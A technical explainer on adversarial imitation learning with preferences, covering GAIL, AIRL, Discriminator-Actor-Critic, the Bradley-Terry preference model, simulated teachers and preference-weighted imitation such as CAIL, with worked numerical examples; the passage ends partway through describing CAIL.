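# Adversarial imitation learning from preferences

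## What do demonstrations and preferences each tell a learning agent?

Adversarial imitation learning methods train an agent, such as the program that controls a robot, to copy recorded behaviour. The agent trains against a discriminator, a second neural network that learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's and whose output serves as the agent's reward. The original methods learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone or something doing the task. Since 2018 researchers have tried to use pairwise preferences as well, which are judgements that one of two behaviours is better than the other. Most of the resulting methods need both kinds of data, but a few work without demonstrations.

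Demonstrations and preferences both substitute for a reward function that is hard to write. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from this function, which scores what it does at every step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Nobody knows exactly what the reward function for such a task should be, and an agent trained on a rough approximation will often score well without doing what its designers wanted.

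### A robot arm and a window

A smaller task, "window open", is enough to introduce the basic vocabulary. It is one of 50 manipulation tasks for one simulated robot arm in Meta-World, a benchmark that *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes and repairs. The arm has to push the handle of a sliding window to the left edge, and the window is in a different place at each attempt.

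At every step the agent receives a state and answers with an action. As Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues (2023) set the task up in *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences*, the state is a list of 39 numbers covering the position of the gripper, the gap between its fingers, the position and orientation of nearby objects (all of this for the current moment and the one before) and a target position. The action is four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to set the finger gap. The agent's policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. An attempt lasts 250 steps, and the full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory; a shorter stretch of it is a segment. If a reward r is available at each step, the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

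return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

One more quantity matters for everything that follows. The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, again with later visits discounted. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define it as

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

The sum counts visits to state s, with later visits discounted, and the factor in front gives the share of those visits on which the policy takes action a. If γ is 0.99, a policy that brings the gripper to the handle at step 40 adds 0.67 to the count for that visit, and one that gets there at step 140 adds 0.24. Multiplying ρ(s, a) by r(s, a) and adding over all pairs gives the policy's expected return, so the occupancy measure is enough to evaluate a policy under any reward function. Ho and Ermon also cite a proof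 that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. Adversarial methods therefore imitate the expert by trying to match its occupancy measure, since an agent that matches it exactly behaves as the expert does.

### One good way to act, or an ordering of many

A demonstration of the window task contains a lot of information. It records 250 states and the four action numbers the demonstrator chose in each, so it shows where to approach the handle, how fast, and when to start pushing. Neighbouring steps are similar, so the 1,000 action numbers carry much less information than 1,000 independent numbers would. But even one demonstration shows a complete way to succeed, which an agent moving at random might take very long to find.

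Taranovic and colleagues note that demonstrating a task is cumbersome and that some teachers cannot perform it well at all. For example, a person can recognise a good gait in a simulated four-legged robot without being able to steer its joints. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) also point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that an agent that only copies a human cannot do much better than that human.

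A demonstration does not show how other behaviours rank against each other. Suppose a robot fails twice at the window. In the first attempt, the gripper reaches the handle, moves it halfway and stalls. In the second, it follows the expert's path closely but a few centimetres too high, and never touches the handle. A recording of a success does not settle which failure is better. A learner can assume that behaviour nearer to the demonstration is better, but the algorithm's designer supplies that assumption and has to choose what "nearer" means. Here, the assumption might favour the second attempt, which achieved nothing. Microsoft Research's *Unifying learning from preferences and demonstration via a ranking game* argues that even with infinitely many expert demonstrations, a robot knows only the best behaviour and has no ordering over the others.

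A preference label ranks one of the agent's trajectories above another. Because the agent produces both and the teacher only compares them, the label covers behaviour that the agent really exhibits, including its failures. But each label carries at most one bit of information, and less when the answer was predictable. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, or roughly 700 to 1,200 comparisons an hour. Ibarz and colleagues put the yield at "a few hundred bits per hour per human".

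The usefulness of preference labels also depends on the behaviour shown in the clips. If neither clip shows the arm near the window, choosing between them gives the agent almost no information about opening it. Ibarz and colleagues saw this in the Atari games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where reward is rare and hard to reach, and agents trained from preferences alone made no progress. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same level of play. The gain did not extend to every game, and in Enduro, where the human expert played rather poorly, demonstrations made performance worse.

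### From a comparison to a number

An agent cannot train on a pile of comparisons directly in the standard approach. It needs a score, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. The model assumes that every segment has a hidden score, and that the probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. In preference learning the score of a segment is the sum of predicted rewards over its steps, written R here:

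P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Chess players will know the idea from Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' points gives the odds of a win.

Suppose that a reward network predicts a return of 3 for clip A and 2 for clip B. Then exp 3 is about 20.1 and exp 2 about 7.4, and the predicted probability that the teacher picks A is 20.1 / 27.5, or 0.73. Training compares this prediction with the actual label through the cross-entropy loss,

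loss = −[y log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) log P(B preferred to A)]

where y is 1 if the teacher chose A, 0 if the teacher chose B, and ½ for a tie. If the teacher chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, and training widens the gap between the two returns a little. If the teacher chose B, the loss is about 1.31 and training pushes the gap the other way, with nearly three times the force (the push is proportional to the probability that the network gave to the wrong answer, 0.73 as against 0.27).

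The formula uses only the difference between returns. Predictions of 103 and 102 would fit the label just as well, so comparing equally long clips cannot determine the absolute level of reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before the agent sees them. They also assume that a person answers at random one time in ten. In the example, this lowers the prediction from 0.73 to 0.71. More usefully, it keeps any prediction from rising above 0.95, so one mistaken answer on an obvious pair does not produce a very large loss.

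### The standard preference pipeline

Christiano and colleagues put these pieces together into the procedure that later work takes as its starting point. It needs no demonstrations.

1. **Compare segments.** The agent acts in its environment, and a person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or says that the two cannot be compared, in which case the system drops the pair. To choose pairs, the system trains several reward networks and asks about the clips on which they disagree most.
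2. **Fit a reward.** The reward networks train on all labels so far, with the Bradley-Terry loss.
3. **Train the agent.** A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy on the predicted reward. The new policy behaves differently, which supplies new clips for the first step.

The three processes run in parallel, and it matters that labels are collected throughout training. When the experimenters collected all their labels at the beginning, the network learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so it rallied endlessly. New labels revise the learned reward, but it is still static in the sense that it scores a clip without reference to the agent's current policy, whereas a discriminator's output depends on that policy.

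With 700 human labels per task, the method came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. It could also teach behaviors that had no reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

### What the experiments have in common

Most later experiments reuse a small set of tasks. The older tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where simple bodies such as Hopper, Half Cheetah, Walker and Ant have to move forward. Their scores mean little without reference points. In the benchmark that Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) report in *IMITATION*, a library of reference implementations, a random policy scores −272 on Half Cheetah and an expert scores 3,465, while on Hopper the figures are −60 and 2,631. In their usual form, some of these tasks end as soon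 as the robot falls over, so the length of an attempt reveals part of the goal. Christiano and colleagues removed this early ending so that feedback would be the agent's only guidance, and Gleave and colleagues warn that varying attempt lengths have confounded earlier evaluations.

Meta-World supplies the manipulation tasks, and performance is usually measured by the share of successful attempts. McLean and colleagues found that the benchmark's original reward functions had been replaced without documentation. For one task, the reward at success was around 1,200 in the old version and is 10 in the new one. One multi-task algorithm succeeded 26% of the time under the old rewards and 74% under the new ones, so success rates from papers that used different versions are not comparable.

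The usual reinforcement learning algorithm is soft actor-critic, or SAC, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) present in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. It trains two kinds of network together, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the return from each action. The actor maximises expected return plus an entropy bonus, which keeps its choices as random as the task allows and helps it explore. SAC is also off-policy, meaning that it stores old experience and reuses it, whereas the algorithms in Christiano and colleagues' experiments learn mainly from fresh data. Reusing experience greatly reduces the interaction needed, but the stored rewards become outdated whenever the reward network that predicted them changes. *PEBBLE* (2021), an off-policy preference method and a common baseline, therefore relabels all past experience after every update of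 the reward network. It also has the agent explore without any reward at first, so that the earliest clips are worth comparing.

### Teachers that are programs

In most of these experiments, a simulated teacher replaces the human labeller. It is a short program that adds up the task's true reward in each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. The agent never sees the reward. This makes experiments fast, and the true reward gives an exact measure of success. It also removes most of what is difficult about human judgement, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines a set of flawed teachers alongside the perfect one. The table shows how each teacher would respond to two pairs of clips, with thresholds for skipping (4) and for ties (2) chosen for illustration.

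| Simulated teacher | Rule | True returns 3 and 2 | True returns 8 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always names the higher return | First clip | First clip |
| Stochastic | Draws its answer from the Bradley-Terry model | First clip, 73% of the time | First clip, 99.8% |
| Mistaken | Oracle, but flips one answer in ten | First clip, 90% | First clip, 90% |
| Skipping | Gives no label if both returns are low | No label | First clip |
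| Equal | Declares a tie if the returns are close | Tie | First clip |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | Depends on when the reward came | Depends on when the reward came |

The stochastic teacher mostly mislabels pairs that are close in quality. The mistaken teacher is as likely to mislabel an easy pair as a hard one, and *Residual Reward Models* (2025) observes that no reward function can therefore explain its labels. In Lee and colleagues' tests, PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method both learned well from correct labels, but often learned poorly from either teacher.

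People's labelling mistakes can also depend on what the clips show, as when two clips look alike or the detail that decides between them is barely visible. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) modelled such mistakes in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. These mistakes follow a pattern that a reward network can learn. A leading method for filtering out random label errors did markedly worse in some of these settings, and methods with no filter beat it in most of them.

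A deeper doubt is whether people judge clips by summed reward at all. Suppose the agent in the window task loses one point per step until the window is open. A clip in which the gripper heads for the handle and a clip in which it drifts away then have the same return, so an oracle would rate them equally, but most people would prefer the first. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a similar pair to argue that people judge by regret, roughly how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a regret model had already fitted human choices better than summed reward did. Summed reward is still the most common assumption, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), partly because it is simpler to learn with.

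Direct comparisons suggest that using human labels instead of simulated ones often reduces performance modestly, but the size of the loss is hard to predict. In Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, where they were better, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour an upright robot. However, these human results come from single runs, and one of the researchers did the labelling for two of the tasks. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with scripted teachers and 75.5 with human ones over seven datasets. With human teachers, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8 on one walking dataset and rose slightly on a hopping one.

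All of these comparisons concern methods that learn a reward from preferences in the standard way. There is less evidence about the adversarial methods. Taranovic and colleagues used an oracle throughout and left human data to future work. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) tested Taranovic and colleagues' method against their own, but they also simulated the demonstrators, using agents trained on the true reward.

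## How does adversarial imitation turn demonstrations into a reward?

The basic adversarial methods need demonstrations but no preference labels. They also need a real or simulated environment in which the agent can practise. Ho and Ermon designed the first of these methods to avoid the weaknesses of two older approaches.

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. It requires no practice, but its errors compound. An arm that drifts a centimetre from the demonstrated path enters a state that no recording covers, and its next error is likely to be larger. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour, then trains an agent on it. Compounding errors matter less because the reward function scores whole trajectories. However, many IRL algorithms must solve a full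 reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the candidate reward.

Ho and Ermon proved that the two stages of IRL, recovering a reward and training an agent on it, together match the agent's occupancy measure to the expert's. If nothing restricts the reward function, the match is exact, so an algorithm could aim for it directly and skip the reward. Exact matching is impractical because a few recordings cover only a tiny part of a large state space, and the agent would have to avoid every state-action pair that they happened to miss. Ho and Ermon needed a smoother measure of the difference between two distributions that an algorithm could estimate from samples, and they found one in generative adversarial networks.

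### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two neural networks against each other. A generator turns random noise into samples, such as images of handwritten digits. A discriminator receives a sample x and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x came from the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks train on one objective, which the discriminator maximises and the generator minimises:

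min over G, max over D:  E_data[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))]

The first term is high when D assigns values near 1 to real samples, and the second is high when D assigns values near 0 to generated samples.

A short calculation gives the best possible discriminator. Suppose a sample x has probability p in the data and q under the generator. Its contribution to the objective is p log D + q log(1 − D), which is largest at

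D(x) = p / (p + q)

With this discriminator, the objective equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the log ratio of two distributions' probabilities over samples from the first. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of each distribution's KL divergence from an equal mixture of the two. It is zero only when the distributions are identical and never exceeds log 2. Minimising the objective therefore brings the generator's distribution closer to the data distribution, and at the optimum D is ½ everywhere.

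Training the discriminator to completion after every change to the generator would be slow and, on a finite dataset, would cause overfitting, so Goodfellow and colleagues alternated between short updates of each network. They also noticed that early in training, when the generator is poor, the discriminator rejects its samples with near certainty, and small improvements barely change the objective. The same problem occurs in imitation learning. According to *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), an overconfident discriminator can leave the policy without an informative reward early in training.

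### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, puts the policy in the generator's place and pairs of states and actions in the place of images. The objective becomes

min over π, max over D:  E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy and λ sets how strongly the algorithm favours random behaviour. (Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task but one.) In their own formulas D is high for the agent. Here it is high for the expert throughout.

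The algorithm repeats four steps.

1. **Collect rollouts.** The agent acts in the environment with its current policy and records the states and actions.
2. **Train the discriminator.** It receives pairs from the demonstrations with the label 1 and pairs from the new rollouts with the label 0. One gradient step reduces its cross-entropy loss. This is the same loss that fits a reward network to preference labels, except that the label now records where a pair came from and does not say how good it is.
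3. **Convert the output to a reward.** Each pair in the rollouts earns r(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a)), which is higher the more the pair resembles the expert's.
4. **Update the policy.** A reinforcement learning step raises the expected return under this reward. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

An image generator does not need the third step, because its training can calculate how changing each pixel would alter the discriminator's output and adjust the generator accordingly. An agent's actions affect later states through an environment whose workings are unknown, so this calculation can't be done and the discriminator's output has to serve as a reward. The agent maximises that reward over the whole trajectory, so an action that looks slightly unlike the expert's can still be worth taking if it brings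 the arm back to the expert's path.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from agents trained on the true reward. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. On the harder MuJoCo tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On Humanoid, the most complex task, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got past 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, a simple arm task. GAIL's main drawback was that it needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert had.

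GAIL outperforms cloning, even though both would reproduce the expert exactly given unlimited data. Cloning matches the expert's choice of action in the states the expert visited. Adversarial methods also push the agent to visit those states as often as the expert does, and this contributed most to their better performance in the experiments in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019).

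### Two actions in one state

A single state with two possible actions is enough to show what the discriminator measures. Suppose that the expert picks action A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the agent picks each 50% of the time. Suppose also that both reach this state equally often. The ideal discriminator then outputs

D(A) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615
D(B) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286

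Neither output is close to 0 or 1, because both actions are common in both datasets. A classifier that guessed "expert" for every A and "agent" for every B would be right only 65% of the time.

The log density ratio expresses the same information on a more convenient scale. It is the logarithm of how much likelier a pair is under the expert than under the agent, and it follows directly from an ideal discriminator's output:

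log(ρ_expert / ρ_agent) = log D − log(1 − D)

For A this is log(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47, and for B it is log(0.2 / 0.5) = −0.92. The value is positive for actions the agent takes less often than the expert and negative for actions it takes more often. The ratio also depends on how often the expert and the agent visit the state. If the expert visited this state twice as often as the agent, both values would rise by log 2, to 1.16 and −0.22, which would encourage the agent to visit it more.

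*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) splits adversarial methods into two stages. The discriminator estimates the density ratio, and a formula then turns that ratio into a reward. Most research has focused on the first stage, but the formulas differ a good deal. GAIL's reward is always positive, while a common variant, log D, is always negative. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a successor discussed below, uses the log density ratio itself. Chirra and colleagues had a language model propose new formulas by recombining old ones, and tested 200 of them on a small arcade game. The best-performing formula was 0.5 · σ(x) · (tanh x + 1), where x is the log density ratio and σ is the logistic function. They call the resulting algorithm DAIL.

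| Reward formula | Reward for A, agent at 50% | Reward for B, agent at 50% | Reward for either, agent at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL: −log(1 − D) | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Variant: log D | −0.49 | −1.25 | −0.69 |
| AIRL: log D − log(1 − D) | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0 |
| DAIL | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

All four formulas give A a higher reward, so they all push the agent in the right direction. GAIL's formula grows without limit as D approaches 1, which *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) identifies as a source of unstable learning. DAIL's formula stays between 0 and 1 and gives almost no reward to pairs with a log ratio below about −1.8, which Chirra and colleagues associate with near-random behaviour. On the game used for the search, DAIL brought the agent's behaviour 20% closer to the expert's than GAIL did. It also did better on most measures in games and robot tasks that the search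 had not used. Unlike the other three, DAIL's formula does not correspond to minimising a known divergence, so it has no theoretical guarantee.

We can check AIRL's guarantee in the example. The agent's average reward is 0.5 × 0.47 + 0.5 × (−0.92), or −0.22, which is the negative of the KL divergence of the agent's behaviour from the expert's. KL divergence is never negative, so the agent's average reward can't rise above zero as long as the discriminator stays optimal as the agent changes. The average reaches zero only when the agent's behaviour matches the expert's.

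### The reward moves with the agent

That proviso matters because if training overshoots and the agent now picks A 90% of the time, the discriminator's ideal outputs change even though the expert has not.

| Agent's probability of A | D(A) | D(B) | Log ratio for A | Log ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.615 | 0.286 | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| 80%, matching the expert | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.471 | 0.667 | −0.12 | 0.69 |

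When the agent chooses A 90% of the time, B earns a higher reward than A. B is no better for the task than before, and the expert still prefers A by four to one, but the agent now chooses A more often than the expert does. The reward corrects the agent's current behaviour, and the correction disappears once the agent matches the expert.

Saving the discriminator from an earlier stage does not solve this. An agent that maximised only the first row's reward would pick A every time, which would move it further in the direction of the third row. The expert's 80% is the best policy only if the discriminator continues to be updated as the agent changes.

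So this kind of reward cannot rank trajectories by itself. Take the two failed attempts at the window from the previous section, one that moved the handle halfway and one that passed above it. Early in training, their scores depend on how common each kind of failure is in the agent's own data. If the agent often stalls with the window half open, the discriminator learns to give that behaviour a low score. At the end of training, D is ½ on everything the expert and the agent do, so all trajectories of the same length made up of such behaviour earn the same return. By then neither the expert nor the agent fails in these ways, and the theory does not constrain the discriminator's output for behaviour that neither produces, so either attempt might score higher.

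For this reason, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward, and *f-IRL* (2020) makes the same objection to several related methods. The same problem is also the main obstacle to adding preferences. The Bradley-Terry model ties a label that one trajectory is better than another to the difference between their scores. If the scores are discriminator outputs, that difference can shrink or change sign as the agent changes, even though the label remains true.

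The changing reward also has a practical drawback. Robotics researchers often train a simulated humanoid with two rewards, one from a discriminator that encourages natural movement and another for the task. *FMP* (2026) points out that each new policy in these systems needs a newly trained discriminator and access to the whole motion dataset during training. Some recent methods, including *FMP*, replace the discriminator with a generative model trained once, in advance, on the motion data.

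### AIRL: a discriminator with a reward inside

Fu and colleagues kept the adversarial game but changed the form of the discriminator. GAIL's is an ordinary network that can compute its output in any way. AIRL's has to be

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

where f is a learned function and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy gives to the action. The algorithm knows this probability and fills it in. The idea comes from *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016), which proved that one form of IRL is equivalent to a generative adversarial network whose discriminator receives the generator's probabilities as an input. In that form of IRL, called maximum-entropy IRL, the expert usually acts well but not always, and better behaviour is exponentially more likely.

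The reward for the agent is the log density ratio, and with this discriminator it simplifies to

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

so the agent's current behaviour appears in a term of its own. In the two-action example, the ideal f is the logarithm of the expert's probabilities, −0.22 for A and −1.61 for B. While the agent is at 50%, subtracting log 0.5 gives the familiar 0.47 and −0.92. When it reaches 80%, the rewards fall to zero but f is still −0.22 and −1.61, and still places A above B. The agent trains on a moving reward, as in GAIL, and at the end there is a function to keep.

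The separation is this clean only because the expert and the agent reach the state equally often. In general, the ideal f also contains the log ratio of the expert's visit frequency to the agent's, so it shifts during training and settles as the two frequencies come to match.

Even a settled f is flawed as a reward because it scores an action by how good it is in this particular environment, which mixes what the expert wants with how the environment works. Suppose one reward function for the window task gives reward only when the window is open. A second also adds reward for moving towards the handle and subtracts it for moving away. If the extra term has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state and Φ is any function of the state, a 1999 theorem guarantees that both functions have the same optimal policy, so no number of optimal demonstrations can distinguish them. But if someone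 moved the handle, the second reward would send the arm to the wrong place.

Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms have the same form as the extra reward and can account for the value of progress, so that g can represent the goal. Fu and colleagues proved that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected. The method also allows g to depend on the action, but the guarantee then no longer holds. The proof does not cover how well g trains new agents in practice.

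AIRL imitated the experts about as well as GAIL did. With 50 demonstrations each, GAIL scored 1,359 on Ant and 1,643 on Half Cheetah, while AIRL, with a g that took actions as input as well as states, scored 1,239 and 1,840. The experts scored 1,538 and 1,811. Restricting g to states made little difference on Ant but cut the Half Cheetah score to 892. AIRL's discriminator classifies one step at a time. Fu and colleagues also tried the 2016 design directly, with a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories, but it overfitted easily and failed on all but the simplest task, scoring −671 on Half Cheetah.

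### Discriminator-Actor-Critic: old data and the end of an episode

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) addressed two practical problems in both GAIL and AIRL. The first is that they need a lot of interaction with the environment. GAIL could learn most MuJoCo tasks from four demonstrations, subsampled to 200 state-action pairs in total, but it sometimes needed 25 million environment steps, which would take a real robot about a month at ten steps a second.

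GAIL wastes much of this practice because it discards its rollouts after each update. Discriminator-Actor-Critic stores them and trains both the agent and the discriminator on the whole store. The agent learns with TD3, an off-policy algorithm similar to SAC. Like PEBBLE, Discriminator-Actor-Critic updates stored rewards. It recomputes them with the latest discriminator whenever it draws old data. The method cut the number of environment steps by a factor of about ten on average.

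Reusing data makes the discriminator compare the expert with a mixture of all the agent's past policies, rather than with its current policy alone. In the two-action example, suppose the agent now chooses A 80% of the time, as the expert does, but half of the stored data dates from when it chose A 50% of the time. The store then contains A 65% of the time. The log ratios are 0.21 for A and −0.56 for B, which push the agent towards still more A even though it already matches the expert. Weighting each stored pair by how likely the current policy is to produce it would correct this, but the weights are hard to estimate and can make training erratic. Kostrikov and colleagues left them out and found that the algorithm worked well anyway.

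The second fault concerns how episodes end. Rewards stop when an episode ends, which is equivalent to a reward of zero at every later step. If the formula is always positive, as GAIL's is, the agent gives up reward by finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state task in which the expert goes from the start to a middle state and then to the goal. A second agent goes back from the middle to the start once before finishing. An ideal discriminator trained on these two trajectories outputs ½ for the first move, ⅔ for the last and 0 for the step back. With γ at 0.99, GAIL's formula gives the detour a higher return than the expert's route, 2.44 compared with 1.78.

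A reward that is always negative has the opposite effect and encourages the agent to end the attempt as soon as it can. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations, so most rewards are negative and the agent may learn to fall over quickly.

On tasks where survival is most of the goal, the effect of the same bias can be mistaken for learning. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator on Hopper with a constant output of 0.5, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 at every step, whatever it did. Without any demonstrations, it reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning. A good GAIL score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything about the expert.

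Discriminator-Actor-Critic fixes this by adding an artificial "absorbing" state that follows every finished attempt and lasts forever. The discriminator learns a reward for this state as it does for any other. An expert that finishes early spends more time there than a slower agent, so the discriminator associates the state with expert behavior. In the three-state task, counting this time gives the direct route a return of 70.0 and the detour 69.0, which restores the correct order.

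Kostrikov and colleagues then tested the change on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks as quickly as possible, using 600 demonstrations that people had recorded in virtual reality. With GAIL's formula and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely. Discriminator-Actor-Critic quickly learned to imitate the people, although their demonstrations were noisy. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues confirmed the value of both changes in a large tuning study, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021). They also found that AIRL's log π term works poorly with SAC.

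## Can preferences decide which behaviour is imitated?

One family of methods keeps preferences out of the discriminator's training objective, which avoids most of the conflict between fixed preference labels and a shifting discriminator. These methods use preferences to choose or weight the discriminator's positive examples (the behaviour it treats as the expert's), and the agent imitates the selected or weighted behaviour. They all need demonstrations, but the demonstrations can be mediocre or even show a different task.

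### Selecting from the agent's own behaviour

In *Task Transfer by Preference-Based Cost Learning*, Jing, Ma and colleagues (2018) started from demonstrations of a related task. For example, the demonstrations might show a four-legged robot walking in every direction, when the new task is to walk in only one. Their method repeats three steps.

1. **Imitate.** The agent trains against a discriminator whose positive examples are, at first, the demonstrations. As in AIRL, the agent's own action probabilities are built into the discriminator, so the method can extract a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed).
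2. **Select.** The agent produces a batch of trajectories and an expert keeps the preferred ones. The expert has to keep at least half, and the algorithm puts a random share of the rejected ones back.
3. **Replace.** The surviving trajectories become the new positive examples. The loop ends when the expert rejects very few, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The expert gives no pairwise labels, only a decision to keep or reject each trajectory. To show that such decisions lead to the right behaviour, Jing and colleagues model them as rejection sampling, a statistical technique that turns samples from one distribution into samples from another by discarding some of them. Let p(τ) be the probability that the current agent produces trajectory τ, and q(τ) the probability under the target task. The expert keeps τ with probability

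P(keep τ) = q(τ) / (M · p(τ))

where M is a constant large enough to stop this from exceeding 1. A trajectory then appears among the survivors with a frequency proportional to p(τ) · q(τ) / (M · p(τ)). The p(τ) cancels, leaving q(τ) / M, so the survivors follow the target distribution.

Suppose the robot walks backwards in 50% of its trajectories, sideways in 30% and forwards in 20%, and the target proportions are 20%, 30% and 50% respectively. The target still includes some backwards and sideways walking because the method builds on maximum-entropy IRL, which allows for an imperfect expert. The ratio of target to current probability is largest for walking forwards, at 0.5 / 0.2, so M is 2.5.

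| Direction | Current probability | Acceptance rate | Product | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Sideways | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| Forwards | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

In theory one round is enough, but the expert in this example keeps only 40% of the batch, which breaks the rule about keeping half, so in practice the change takes several rounds. The derivation also requires M to be finite, which means that the agent must already produce every behaviour the target needs, if only rarely. For example, selection can make forward walking more common only if the agent already walks forward sometimes.

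Real experts probably do not select this way. The acceptance rates depend on both how good each behaviour is and how common it currently is, and few people would know how common it is. Someone who applied the same standard in every round would overshoot the target. Using the three acceptance rates a second time gives 5% backwards, 18% sideways and 77% forwards, and further rounds would remove almost everything but forward walking. That is harmless if only one behaviour is right, but would be a problem if the target included several good ways to do a task.

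In Jing and colleagues' experiments, a program made the selections instead of a human. It used the model's own formula, with a fixed hidden cost equal to the difference between the target and original tasks' costs. By the same arithmetic, this program should overshoot too, but the experiments measured average return on the target task, which overshooting can raise.

On that measure the method worked well. In one task, a simulated arm had demonstrations of reaching either of two points and had to learn to reach the midpoint. After four to six rounds, it did nearly as well as an agent trained directly on the target cost. Across the tasks, fewer than ten rounds of fewer than 100 queries each were enough. On Half Cheetah and Ant, the method did about as well as MAML, which trains a policy to adapt quickly to new tasks but needs the exact target cost. On Ant, the method sometimes needed more rounds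 than MAML.

### Learning how much each demonstration should count

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, worked with a fixed collection of good and bad demonstrations. Their method, CAIL, needs a ranking of a small part of the collection, 5% in their experiments, and no further labels during training. It gives each state-action pair a weight, called its confidence, that determines how much the pair counts as a positive example.

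In the earlier example with two actions, suppose the demonstrations contain A and B equally often, but a good demonstrator would choose A 80% of the time. A weight of 1.6 on A and 0.4 on B turns the 50:50 mixture into 80:20, so an agent that imitates the weighted data learns to choose A 80% of the time.

The ranking provides a way to find such weights. CAIL uses AIRL, whose discriminator contains a reward, so it can add up that reward along each ranked trajectory and check whether the returns match the ranking. If the worse of two trajectories has the higher return, the ranking loss is roughly the gap between the two returns. If the order is right, the loss is close to zero, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss would continue to widen the gap. Each update has three steps.

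1. CAIL calculates how one training step on the weighted demonstrations would change the discriminator, without yet making the change.
2. It computes the ranking loss for this hypothetical discriminator. By differentiating back through the trial step, it finds how each weight affected the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.
3. It trains the real discriminator and the agent with the new weights.

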